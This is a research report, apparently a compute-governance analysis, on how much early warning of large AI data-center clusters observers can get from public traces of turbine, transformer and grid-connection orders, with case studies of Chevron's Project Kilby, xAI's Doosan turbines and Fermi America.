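Within a route, the longest wait largely sets the date, because the waits overlap. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume that a gas turbine takes 36 months to arrive and that a simple gas plant takes 40 months to build. They also assume that 70% of the construction can happen before the turbine arrives, which leaves 12 months of work afterward. The total is therefore four years, compared with more than six if construction began only after the turbine arrived.

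The quickest route the builder can actually use limits the assured warning. That warning equals the longest wait on that route, plus any installation time, minus the delay in learning of the order.

Builders have a strong reason to take that route. Newkirk and colleagues value the computing lost to delay at $2.40 per chip per hour, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. The 500 MW campus has room for about 288,000 chips, so a year's delay would cost about $6 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid campus costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers, or $2 billion for the 400 MW of computers in this example. By opening a year sooner, a builder could gain much more than the plant cost, even if the plant were inefficient.

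Here are three routes for the campus, with a build time of two years and the same observation delays as before.

| Route | Longest wait | Installation after the wait | Warning time | Warning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbines | 5 years for the turbines | 6 months | 5.25 years | 3.45 years |
| New grid connection | 4 years from request to power | None | 3.75 years | 1.95 years |
| Smaller generating units | 18 to 24 months for small turbines | 1 to 6 months | 1.3 to 2.25 years | −0.5 to 0.45 years |

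A builder who could use any of them would choose the smaller units. An observer could then count on about two years' warning at most, and might learn of the order half a year before or half a year after learning of the site. The five-year wait for turbines doesn't extend the warning an observer can count on, though one who did see such a turbine order would still have five years' notice of the plant it was meant for.

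*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) is the source for the small-turbine waits and describes how a developer can put off buying the equipment that takes longest to arrive. In its plan, the campus opens off the grid after about 24 months, with small gas turbines or engines and batteries. The main transformer and high-voltage breaker go in at about 36 months, and the grid connection follows at 48 to 60. The plan favors open-air breakers over metal-enclosed switchgear in the first stage because the breakers arrive sooner. One example uses six turbines and 20 gas engines to supply 340 MW. The 500 MW campus would need about nine turbines and 30 engines, plus some spares.

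Under this plan, the transformer order is not a dependable sign. The cluster runs for a year before the transformer is in place, so an owner who accepts a later grid connection can order the transformer late, even after the first training run has begun. The 36-month date is also optimistic, since Ghosh and colleagues list a lead time of 36 to 52 months for the transformer alone.

Their figures for small turbines may be optimistic too. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030. In response, developers have turned to piston engines and fuel cells. The Shackelford County campus uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, over 2 GW in all, and was close to starting about a year after satellite images showed no clearing there. Developers therefore still seem able to get power quickly at large scale, even if small turbines have become harder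 to get.

On-site generation still has to be feasible at the particular site, and sometimes the longest wait is for something other than the generators. Project Jupiter was due to receive gas through a new pipeline in August 2026. That date passed before the pipeline had an approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May 2027. An observer who saw only the generator orders would have expected the campus too early.

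A grid connection can also take less time than the four-year average. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) estimates that a customer that accepts limits on its power use could get its first electricity in 1 to 1.5 years, compared with 5 to 8 years for a conventional connection that needs major grid works. Those figures leave out work on the customer's own substation. If the campus still needed a new 128-week transformer, that would become the longest wait, and its order would again give 2.7 years of warning. In June, federal regulators told several American grid operators to reform how they connect large customers. The effect on waiting times will probably be small at first, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

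Longer queues for small turbines and engines would raise the assured warning only until another way to get power became quicker. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that an off-grid campus with solar panels and batteries takes 24 months. Ghosh and colleagues give a lead time of 9 to 15 months for batteries, so even the slowest battery order would give only 1.5 years of warning, less than the site would give. The site would be easy to spot, however, because of its size. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, the 500 MW campus would need at least 2,000 MW of them, which would cover about 34 square kilometers.

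## What have real equipment orders revealed, and how early?

The worked example of the 500 MW campus assumes that an observer learns of a firm order within three months. Equipment orders for real AI campuses have become public in less regular ways, through press releases, stock-market disclosures, tax applications and customs records. The best-documented case is Project Kilby, a gas power plant that the oil company Chevron plans to build for a Microsoft data center in West Texas.

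### Chevron's seven turbines

On January 28, 2025, Chevron (2025) announced a partnership with the investment firm Engine No. 1 to power American data centers with natural gas. The partners held a slot reservation for seven of GE Vernova's heavy-duty 7HA turbines. They planned to build up to 4 GW in the "Southeast, Midwest and West", which covers most of the country, and to deliver the first power by the end of 2027. They named no site or customer. In March, S&P Global reported from an energy conference in Houston that Chevron was still discussing its criteria for a site, such as access to gas and carbon storage.

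The date of the reservation is uncertain. Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies business, dated it to "a year and a half ago" in an interview in Blum's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026), published in August 2026. That would mean early 2025. Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) points to an earlier date. Brian Boland, the chief financial officer of Engine No. 1's power business, told Argus in June 2026 that the firm had locked in about 4 GW of turbines within the past three years, before it partnered with Chevron. Seven turbines of 550 MW come to 3.85 GW, so these are almost certainly the same machines. If so, Engine No. 1 reserved them between mid-2023 and January 2025, and as much as 19 months may have passed before the reservation became public.

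Engine No. 1 also bought transformers and breakers early. The January 2025 announcement mentioned only the turbines, and Boland described the other purchases two days after Chevron announced its contract with Microsoft. A campus on the grid would also need transformers and breakers, but the companies publicized them much less than the turbines.

The site was revealed by an air permit application that a company called Energy Forge One filed with the state of Texas on October 17, 2025. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit*, issued a week later, gives coordinates and driving directions to a spot in Reeves County. But it describes the project only as an electric power generation facility, and mentions neither Chevron nor a data center.

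A tax application connected the site to the turbines. Energy Forge One, a Chevron subsidiary, had asked Texas for a tax break, and the state posted the application on November 10 (Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, *Application Details*). In it, Chevron said it had ordered seven GE Vernova turbines for its data center plan and would use five of them in West Texas (McLaughlin, 2026, *Chevron to Fuel Massive Microsoft West Texas Data Center With Natural Gas*). An observer who searched for the company named on the permit could then have worked out the project's location, purpose and approximate size, but not who would use the data center.

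Fortune (2026) reported on April 1 that Chevron and Microsoft had agreed to negotiate exclusively. On June 22, Chevron (2026) announced a 20-year contract for 2.67 GW, with first power in 2028. Construction had not begun when the contract was announced, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026). Chevron expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, so it could still drop the project nearly two years after the project was first announced.

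The first announcement was a poor guide to the size of the campus. The partners spoke of up to 4 GW, but Kilby's plant is two thirds of that, and the campus will add about 2 GW to Microsoft's data center capacity, according to *Chevron subsidiary to generate power with Permian gas for Microsoft data center* (Barton, 2026). One reason for the gap is that the seven turbines were originally meant for several projects in different regions. The number going to West Texas has also changed, with five in the tax application and at least seven in Blum's account from August.

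It was not a good guide to the timing either. In its coverage of Chevron's July earnings call, the energy consultancy RBN Energy (2026) reported that the site will start on 12 smaller turbines and add the seven large ones later. Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant* lists the 12 as Titan 350 units from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of Caterpillar, with a combined capacity of 373 MW and a planned start in 2027. At the ratio used for the 500 MW campus, which could power 288,000 chips, 373 MW is enough for a little over 200,000 if the owner keeps no turbines in reserve. Microsoft could therefore have a very large cluster running before any of the turbines in the January 2025 announcement produce power.

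The announcement gave roughly three years' notice, mostly because the partners explained their plans. An observer who knew only that someone had reserved seven 7HA turbines, and who estimated the cluster's date from their delivery, would have picked a date that was too late.

### xAI's turbines from South Korea

In Chevron's case, the buyer made the order public, but the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility has announced its American orders itself, without naming the customer. According to the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, Doosan announced a contract on October 13, 2025, to supply two 380 MW gas turbines to a major American technology company by the end of 2026.

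On December 17 Doosan announced three more gas turbines for the same customer, to arrive in 2027 and 2028. This time disclosure was compulsory because the contract was worth more than 2.5% of Doosan's revenue of 16.2 trillion won, as Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines* explains. That threshold is about 406 billion won. It rises with the seller's revenue, so a much larger company might not have had to disclose the same sale.

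The announcements said how many turbines were ordered, their power, their delivery dates and that they would supply data centers the customer was building, but did not name the customer. According to The Korea Times' *Doosan chair heads to US*, rumors that it was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were already widespread when SemiAnalysis named xAI on social media and Musk replied "True". Asia Business Daily reported the confirmation on January 6, 2026, twelve weeks after the first contract.

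SemiAnalysis estimated that the five turbines, which produce 1.9 GW in total, could power a cluster of more than 600,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or about 3.2 kW per chip. The simpler arithmetic used for the 500 MW campus, which assumed low power per rack and no spare turbines, would give almost 1.1 million chips. An observer could therefore read the project's power directly from the order but estimate the number of chips only to within a factor of about two.

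An earlier sign may have come in July 2025, when Musk confirmed that xAI was buying a power plant overseas and shipping it to the United States for a data center of up to 2 GW (w.media, *Musk’s xAI buys overseas power plant to power one million AI GPUs*, 2025). The five Doosan turbines have a similar combined capacity. If this was the same purchase, the public learned the user and approximate size three months before the seller announced the first contract. But Musk could have meant a different plant, perhaps an existing one.

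Doosan's next big order is harder to attribute. On March 6, 2026, the company announced that it would supply seven more 380 MW gas turbines to an American company's data center, one a month from May 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*. Later that month, it sold 370 MW of steam turbines and generators for an AI data center. Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* names xAI as the presumed buyer of the steam equipment and also attributes all 12 gas turbines to xAI. Musk's reply covered only the first five, so xAI is a plausible but unconfirmed buyer of the other seven.

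Between the October and March announcements, the wait for delivery rose from at most 14 and a half months for the first two turbines to 38 months for the first of the seven. Some of the increase may reflect the customer's building schedule. Still, in October 2025 a buyer willing to use a manufacturer with no previous gas turbine exports could get a heavy-duty machine in little more than a year, while Siemens Energy was quoting three years or more in August 2026. An observer who assumed the industry's usual lead time would have expected xAI's first two turbines much later than they were due.

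### Transformers that arrived after the cluster had started

xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, shows how little an observer may learn from import records. The company brought it online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Fortune (2024). Counting back the 122 days that construction took gives a start at the beginning of May.

The transformer shipments in the customs data begin in October 2024, at least four weeks after the cluster started. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* describes at least eight shipments from China, totaling 2,218 metric tons. The reporters found them in bills of lading, which list a ship's cargo, through a commercial database called Datamyne. They published about a year after the first shipment and wrote that nobody had reported xAI's use of Chinese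 transformers before.

The records describe the cargo as three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil. They sort the units into two customs tariff brackets, one for ratings from 650 to 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (10 MVA) and one for higher ratings. A unit in the upper bracket could be an 11 MVA transformer for a few buildings or a 150 MVA one for a whole campus.

The cargo's 2,218 tons could be anything from five to 22 large transformers, which the DOE says weigh 100 to 400 tons each. But it came in 1,069 packages averaging about two tons each, so much of it must have been smaller transformers or parts that the manufacturer shipped separately. An observer could tell that someone was equipping a big electrical installation, but not whether it would use 100 MW or 500 MW.

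The importer's name did not help much either. The records list CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate that manages the Memphis site, and an observer needed other documents to connect it to xAI. One such document is the July 2025 county construction permit that Pallone (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites in a letter to Musk.

These transformers may have served a later expansion. By September 2025, Colossus had grown to about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 GB200s, drawing about 300 MW, and xAI was building Colossus 2, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). Someone checking the customs data monthly from October 2024 might have had some notice of that growth. The amount of notice can't be determined from the records because they don't list which building each transformer was for.

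Equipment already at the site gave some warning of the original cluster. Pallone's letter cites a local newspaper article about xAI's temporary gas turbines, published on August 10, 2024, three weeks before the cluster came online. xAI must have arranged for those turbines earlier, but no public trace of an order predates their arrival.

Import records are also generally late evidence, because they date from the equipment's arrival. An observer who learns of a transformer when it lands has a delay Do equal to the whole lead time L, so the warning time, L + I − Do, is just the installation time I, which was six months in the worked example. Longer lead times do not increase this warning. Import records also miss equipment made in the United States. xAI publicized its purchase of other transformers from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean company that does some of its manufacturing there.

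### Turbines without a tenant

The Texas developer Fermi America bought turbines before it had a customer for the power. It was planning Project Matador, an 11 GW private power campus near Amarillo. In 2025 it announced that it would acquire more than 600 MW of existing generating equipment, avoiding the manufacturers' multi-year waits. The main purchase was six Siemens gas turbines and one steam turbine, still in their crates, from Firebird LNG.

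Fermi described its turbines in unusual detail. Together they have a standard rating of 478 MW, but Fermi expected a little over 400 MW at the site's altitude, where thinner air reduces a turbine's output. An observer who knew only the model and number of turbines would have overestimated the plant's output by up to a fifth.

In November 2025, Fermi leased seven mobile turbines totaling 157.5 MW from another supplier, to start in early 2026, according to Power Technology. Industrial Info Resources later reported that Fermi had received six gas turbines, each rated at 50 to 62 MW, that it had ordered from Siemens Energy in September. These are probably the six that came from Firebird, since Fermi made that purchase in conjunction with Siemens Energy and the Firebird model matches that rating. Someone who treated the Firebird and Siemens Energy reports as separate purchases could have counted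 12 turbines instead of six.

So the public knew Project Matador's site, size and intended use, and the turbines had been delivered. But in August 2026, Blum wrote that the project still had no customer. The same was true of GW Ranch, a Texas campus planned by Pacifico Energy, which ordered eight Ansaldo turbines for a data center project in the state.

Fermi may still find a tenant. Chevron took 17 months from announcing its reservation to signing Microsoft, and by August 2026 only 11 months had passed since Fermi's September 2025 order. But an observer could not have told from the machines which developer would succeed. If anything, Fermi looked further along, because it had chosen a site and taken delivery, while Chevron had only reserved a place in a factory's schedule.

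### The warning from each order

Warning time in the table runs from the first public trace to first power. Doosan has announced only delivery dates, so its two rows add 6 to 18 months after delivery for installation.

| Equipment | Ordered | First public trace | Site named | AI user named | First power | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven GE Vernova turbines, Project Kilby | Reserved between mid-2023 and January 2025 | January 28, 2025 | October 24, 2025 | April 1, 2026 (talks); June 22, 2026 (contract) | 2028, planned | 2.9 to 3.9 years |
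| First two Doosan turbines, xAI | By October 13, 2025 | October 13, 2025 | Not in Doosan's announcements | By January 6, 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, estimated | 1.7 to 2.7 years |
| Seven more Doosan turbines | By March 6, 2026 | March 6, 2026 | Not in Doosan's announcements | xAI presumed, not confirmed | Late 2029 to late 2030, estimated | 3.7 to 4.7 years |
| Chinese transformers, Colossus | Unknown | October 2024 in customs data; about a year later in the press | By August 10, 2024 | By August 10, 2024 | Labor Day weekend, 2024 | None |
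| Siemens turbines, Project Matador | By September 2025 | 2025 | Near Amarillo | None by August 2026 | No cluster yet | Not applicable |

Only Colossus has a first-power date that has already passed. The other warning times are based on planned dates, which can slip. Chevron's partnership first aimed for the end of 2027 and now expects power in 2028. Each such delay lengthens the warning time, so the figures depend as much on the pace of the projects as on how useful the orders are as an early signal.

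Kilby gives the clearest warning gain. Work on the site had not started on June 22, 2026, so the turbine announcement came at least 17 months before a satellite could photograph any construction, compared with the 11 months the formula gave for a transformer order on the 500 MW campus. An observer who needed to know the location had to wait for the permit notice, which reduces the gain to at least about eight months. An observer who also needed to know the user had to wait for the report of exclusive talks, which reduces it to at least two and a half months.

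The gain may well be negative for xAI's first two Doosan turbines. Colossus 2 was already under construction in September 2025, a month before Doosan announced the order. If the turbines are for that campus, an observer could have noticed the site first, and the order was a sign that the site would grow. If they are for a new campus, the gain could be more than a year.

The delay in learning of an order also varied far more than the three months in the worked example. Doosan announced its contracts when it signed them or soon after. Engine No. 1's reservation may have stayed private for more than a year and a half, and the order for Colossus's transformers was reported long after they arrived.

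### What the seller knew

Better access to manufacturers' records would have helped in some of these cases but not others. Doosan knew in October 2025 that its customer was xAI, so a government that could read the contract would have learned the name twelve weeks before the public did, and perhaps the delivery address too. Access would have helped more with the Chinese transformers, because a contract would have shown the order date and exact ratings, which the customs data lack.

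In January 2025, Chevron had no customer and had not picked a site, so even a complete copy of its reservation with GE Vernova would have listed only an energy company and seven turbines, not Microsoft. The earliest orders therefore cannot always reveal where a cluster will be or who will run it. A developer that reserves equipment years ahead to attract a customer does so before either has been decided, whereas a company that buys for its own use, as xAI did, has usually decided both.

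Most of these traces were also voluntary. Developers now commonly announce agreements for specific turbines to show that they are serious, according to the climate news site Heatmap. One group led by the power company NRG, for example, advertised its rights to two 7HA turbines by 2029. Chevron and Fermi had customers and investors to win, so they had good reason to publish the number and model of their machines. Even when they announce an order, suppliers often withhold the customer's name. New APR Energy, a provider of mobile turbines, announced that it was sending four of them, totaling over 100 MW, to "a major U.S.-based AI hyperscaler" (a very large data center company).

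All of these are open commercial projects whose owners were not trying to conceal a cluster. An owner who was would issue no press release and would not reply to posts on social media. Without those statements, the public would have first learned of Kilby nine months later than it did, from an air-permit notice for an unexplained power plant. The public could have counted on learning about only three of xAI's five turbines, from the compulsory disclosure in December, which did not name the buyer. The seller had to disclose that order only because it was large for the company.

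## How strongly does an order point to an AI cluster?

When Doosan disclosed an order for three turbines in December 2025, it said they would supply data centers. Most orders come with no such explanation, and the equipment itself is little help in identifying its use, since a gas turbine can generate electricity for a city, a factory or AI chips.

### One machine, many possible customers

The 500 MW campus needs 150 MVA transformers that lower 345 kV to 34.5 kV. Large American wind and solar farms often collect their power at 34.5 kV and raise it for transmission, so one might order a transformer with the same rating and voltages. A manufacturer could probably tell the wind farm's unit from the campus's by details such as how the windings connect. It would have much more trouble telling the campus's unit from one for a large factory or a growing suburb.

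Sometimes the buyer has not decided on the use either. Venture Global, an American company that exports liquefied natural gas (LNG), signed an agreement with GE Vernova and Baker Hughes on October 9, 2026, for up to 16 gas-fired power units of 720 MW each. The units are for its LNG sites and "potential AI data centers", according to *GE Vernova (NYSE: GEV) And Venture Global Lock In $17.2 Billion Power Deal* (Scott, 2026). Even someone who read the contract might not learn how many of the units will power data centers.

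An order often doesn't name the cluster's owner. If a campus connects to the grid, the local utility usually owns the lines and often the substation, so it orders the transformers and breakers in its own name and to its own standard design. Utilities also buy transformers in batches, keep some as spares and decide later where the rest will go. A big new customer can also overload equipment far from its site. S&P Global (2026) links strong demand for transformers, switchgear and substations to grid operators upgrading their networks for higher loads. Some of those upgrades serve data centers, but the orders would name a utility and perhaps a substation in another county.

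The buyer of equipment for an off-grid data center may be a power company. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* describes an order from Twenty20 Energy for ten turbines, totaling up to 250 MW, for data center projects in Georgia and Texas. Without the announcement, which gave the purpose and the states, an observer would have seen a power company buying ten 28 MW turbines of a model that the oil and gas industry has long used to drive compressors.

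### Commitments and options

More than half of a supplier's order book can be slot reservations, which are options rather than firm orders. At GE Vernova, they made up 63 GW, or 54%, of the 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026. The total rose by 16 GW that quarter, which roughly matches 20 GW of new agreements minus 3 GW of shipments. The 20 GW therefore cannot include the 10 GW of reservations that the company converted into firm orders, which were already in the total.

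At 10 GW a quarter, GE Vernova would take about 19 months to convert the 63 GW of reservations into orders. Siemens Energy's customers take six to 12 months on average to turn a reservation into an order. The difference may only mean that GE Vernova's customers have reserved slots further ahead, but it would also appear if some of them never intended to buy.

Comparisons between manufacturers can go wrong for the same reason. Jaffe (2026) sets GE Vernova's 116 GW beside Siemens Energy's 69 GW, but the first figure includes reservations and the second seems to leave them out. Siemens Energy had more firm orders, 69 GW to GE Vernova's 53 GW.

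The third-quarter figures are less detailed. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, puts GE Vernova's new turbine agreements at 52 GW for the first nine months of the year. The company signed 20 GW in the second quarter. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its total grew from 83 GW to 100 GW in the first quarter, so it must have signed at least 17 GW in that period. That leaves at most 15 GW for the third quarter, which fits the slowdown Strazik described in October.

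GE Vernova's total under contract still grew. It was about 124 GW at the end of September if the company shipped 3 GW in each of the first two quarters and 5 GW in the third. Reservations came to about 67 GW if they still made up 54% of the total. The company also raised its year-end forecast from at least 125 GW to at least 130 GW.

### What it costs to walk away

Manufacturers rarely publish their terms for cancelling an order, but Venture Global described some of its own terms in a filing to American regulators. The 16 units total 11.5 GW, and the headline price of $17.2 billion assumes that the company buys all of them. It had reserved only eight, or 5.76 GW, and expected to order the first by the end of 2026 and the others from early 2027. According to Scott, apart from the reservation fees, neither side has to buy or supply anything it has not already committed to. An observer in mid-October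 could therefore have recorded 11.5 GW, 5.76 GW or nothing, depending on whether they counted announcements, reservations or firm orders.

The agreement could also lead to double counting in totals of the industry's backlog. It names two suppliers, and if each makes part of the same power unit, both may include that unit in their order books.

Orders can also be duplicated when the contracts don't overlap. Suppose three developers each reserve 500 MW of turbines, hoping to attract the same AI company. Only one wins, but the manufacturers record 1,500 MW of orders. A single developer might also reserve slots at two factories and keep whichever comes first. The fee discourages this, though perhaps not by much, since a year's delay would cost the owner of the example campus about $6 billion in lost computing.

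Some buyers reserve equipment before they have a customer or a site, as Chevron did with seven turbines and the developers pv magazine described do with transformers. No reliable count of such bookings seems to exist. Still, a paid reservation is better evidence of a real project than the cheap requests that fill the queue for grid connections in Texas.

A canceled reservation may not show up in the manufacturer's total backlog. Demand is so strong that the manufacturer can sell the slot to another buyer, which leaves the backlog unchanged even though one project has been dropped and another has taken its place. An observer would have to track individual slots to notice.

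### Data centers' share of the orders

Data centers clearly buy a large and growing share of this equipment, but the published figures measure that share differently. ServerNews, citing Datacenter Dynamics, reports that GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries and that data center operators make up 20% of them, counted by number of customers rather than by gigawatts. Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump* gives an older figure, with hyperscalers accounting for about a third of paid reservations in the third quarter of 2025.

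The two figures are compatible. If 20 of 100 customers are data center operators and each buys twice as much as each of the other 80, the operators buy 40 of 120 units, or a third. But the figures are a year apart, and neither is likely to include all the turbines that will power data centers. Chevron, for example, would probably be counted as an oil company even if its turbines were for data centers.

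Data centers made up 10% of transformer manufacturer Prolec GE's sales in 2024, and the company expected 20% in 2025, according to the newsletter Briefs. Data center orders for GE Vernova's electrical equipment have grown faster. Hyperscale data centers ordered $600 million of it in 2024 and $900 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Utility Dive. *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026) reports that data centers ordered more than $5 billion in the first half of 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025.

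GE Vernova earns roughly $300 million for each gigawatt of data center capacity it serves. At that rate, $5 billion would equip about 17 GW, nearly as much as the 19.6 GW total for all AI data centers in Epoch AI's database. The conversion is crude because customers may now be buying more equipment per gigawatt or ordering several years' supply at once. Some of the capacity will serve ordinary cloud computing.

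Demand from elsewhere is also strong. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July Strazik described an increasingly diverse group of turbine customers and named Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico among the countries where the company was discussing sales. LNG plants and utilities that want more reliable grids are waiting in the same queue as data centers. If an observer knows only that someone has ordered a large turbine, a data center is a reasonable guess, but probably not the most likely buyer.

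### What published totals hide

GE Vernova took $29.3 billion of orders in the third quarter and ended it with a backlog of $197 billion, according to *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026). Only $104 billion of the backlog is equipment, which includes gas turbines, transformers and wind turbines. The other $93 billion is service work, much of it on existing machines.

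Dollar totals are also a poor guide to physical quantities. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt of gas equipment to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The value of its orders could therefore rise by almost half with no increase in the capacity ordered.

Counts of machines are better. In the second quarter, customers ordered 52 heavy-duty turbines, 15 of them from the large HA class, and 61 aircraft-derived ones. But the counts don't show who bought each machine, where it will go or what it will power. An order for an undeclared campus the size of Pacifico Energy's, with eight turbines totaling 624 MW, would have been about 3% of the 20 GW that GE Vernova signed that quarter, and nobody could have picked it out of the total.

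Commercial databases provide some of the missing detail. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* mentions more than $55 billion of projects that involve the company's equipment, including more than $15 billion in the United States and Canada. Those amounts are the value of whole projects, so one can't subtract them from the backlog to find how much is unexplained. An owner who wanted to hide a cluster would also try to keep it out of such a database or have it listed as something else.

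### A base-rate example

A monitoring body would care more about whether an order is for an undeclared cluster than whether it is for a data center. Orders for undeclared clusters are presumably rare, which limits how much the body could learn from even a good test.

Suppose that 1 order in 200 is for an undeclared cluster, and that a test marks 90% of those orders as suspicious but also marks 20% of ordinary ones. Out of 20,000 orders, the test would mark 90 of the 100 orders for undeclared clusters and 3,980 of the 19,900 ordinary orders. Only 90 of the 4,070 suspicious orders, or about 2%, would be for undeclared clusters.

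A hypothetical second sign, independent of the first, appears in 50% of orders for undeclared clusters and 5% of other orders, so it is ten times as common in the first group.

| Orders | For undeclared clusters | Ordinary | Share for undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Suspicious on the first test | 90 | 3,980 | 2.2% |
| Suspicious, with the second sign | 45 | 199 | 18.4% |

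The second sign raises the probability to about 18% and cuts the list from 4,070 orders to 244. It also removes half of the orders the analysts were looking for. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 69%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two signs are independent. A buyer who wants to keep rivals from bidding up land prices may both use an unfamiliar company name and delay filing for permits, so one innocent motive can produce both signs. If the second sign appeared in 15% of the ordinary orders that look suspicious, rather than 5%, the probability would be 7% instead of 18%.

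The starting rate matters just as much. If only 1 order in 2,000 were for an undeclared cluster, the first test would put the probability at 0.2%, and the second sign would raise it to 2%. A single campus may also need separate orders for turbines, transformers and breakers, so analysts would do better to group orders by project before counting them.

### Narrowing the field

These percentages describe a search through all orders, but an observer can exclude many at the start, most easily by size. A campus of several hundred megawatts needs large transformers or many generators, while most transformer buyers want much smaller units. If a size limit removed nine in ten ordinary orders and none of those for undeclared clusters, the share of orders that were for undeclared clusters would rise from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 21. A suspicious order would then have an 18% chance of being for an undeclared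 cluster even without a second sign, provided that the first test did not already use size. The limit would miss an owner who split the purchase into small orders.

A customer who pays extra for early delivery, or accepts a manufacturer that utilities would reject, is more likely to be building an AI campus than replacing an old substation. Haste therefore helps to identify data centers, but it does little to distinguish undeclared clusters from declared ones, because owners of declared clusters are in a hurry too.

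An unexplained buyer has a similar weakness as evidence. Chevron, xAI and Meta have all used companies with unfamiliar names for permits, imports or land. If ordinary developers often do this, a concealed project is not ten times as likely as an ordinary one to have an obscure buyer, and perhaps not even twice as likely. An obscure buyer is stronger evidence of concealment if it cannot name a site or a customer when asked.

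The most useful sign of an AI cluster may be an equipment order with no matching grid project. A utility that buys five 150 MVA transformers should normally have a substation to build, old units to replace or a policy of keeping spares. A company that buys 600 MW of turbines should eventually need a permit, a gas supply and somewhere to send the power. But Chevron applied for a permit almost nine months after it announced its turbines, so missing paperwork means little in the first months after an order. It becomes stronger evidence with each month that passes, but waiting leaves less warning time.

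Orders for some new equipment could point more clearly to a data center. In the third quarter, GE Vernova signed its first agreement to supply a hyperscaler with medium-voltage uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running through an outage. Another hyperscaler ordered a 6 MW solid-state transformer, which converts power with electronic switches. Both products suit data centers far better than suburbs or gas plants. They are still new, though, and an owner who wants to hide a data center can buy conventional equipment.

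An observer needs a stronger sign to justify a more serious response. A 2% chance is more than four times the starting rate and could justify a look at public records. An 18% chance is enough to ask where the equipment is going and check a satellite image of the address, but it is far too low to accuse anyone of breaking an agreement, because more than four in five of the buyers on the list would be innocent.

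## Can equipment already bought or installed remove the warning?

An equipment order can give warning only if the owner of the cluster has to place one. If the owner already has suitable transformers, observers have no new order to find. A utility can also use its spares, a developer can buy used turbines, and an AI company can move into a factory or cryptocurrency mine that already has a large grid connection.

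In the campus calendar, the transformer order gives 2.7 years of warning and the site gives 1.8. Stored transformers would have to leave the yard only about six months before the campus opens, to allow time for installation and testing. An observer who learned of the move three months later would have only three months of warning from the transformers. But crews would still need two years to build the campus, so the site would give 1.8 years. Using stored transformers would therefore shorten the observer's warning by 0.9 years.

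Suppose the developer ordered those transformers in January 2026, before choosing a site, and received them in mid-2028. The order then comes five years before the campus opens in January 2031, instead of three. An observer who heard of it within three months would know almost five years ahead that the developer could equip several hundred megawatts. But the order would not show where or when the developer would use the transformers, and the developer might later sell them or keep them as spares. A count of purchases would suggest a project in 2026, before one existed, and miss the actual project in 2028. The observer would have to estimate how much equipment the developer holds to judge what it could build.

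### Builders' stores and supply agreements

Stored equipment can end up in a different project from the one it was ordered for. Fermi America bought crated turbines from Firebird LNG for a data center campus near Amarillo, but an observer who had seen the original order would probably have expected them to power a gas export plant.

Power equipment stores fairly well. A large transformer can stand unused for years if its owner checks it regularly and keeps moisture out of the insulation, usually by filling the tank with oil or dry gas. Stored turbines need protection from corrosion, and their control systems may need replacing. AI chips lose value much faster because each new generation does more work per watt. A builder might therefore buy transformers years before needing them, but has good reason to buy chips late.

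AI companies don't publish inventories of their transformers, so the closest evidence of their stock is their supply agreements. These are weaker evidence than an inventory would be, because they cover equipment that the manufacturer hasn't made yet.

EnkiAI's *Hitachi Energy Grid Infrastructure 2026, $4.5B for Amazon* describes $4.5 billion that the transformer manufacturer Hitachi Energy is investing in its own production capacity. It documents no purchase by Amazon, although its title suggests a huge order. The agreement that Hitachi Energy (2025) announced with Amazon Web Services in March 2025 covers software, including a system that helps utilities manage the trees near their power lines. Amazon may have unannounced supply agreements, but neither document is evidence of a transformer stockpile.

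Grid companies are more open about their agreements. Power Technology's *Hitachi signs $398m transformer deal to support France’s grid expansion* (2026) reports that Hitachi Energy will supply the French distribution company Enedis with transformers worth €350 million. Industrial News' *Hitachi Energy signs 8-year transformer and reactor order with Svenska kraftnät* describes an agreement with Sweden's transmission operator for units of up to 750 MVA, to be delivered between 2027 and 2032. A single 750 MVA transformer could carry the full load of the 500 MW campus. The Swedish units will go to both new and existing substations, but the announcement does not list each unit's destination.

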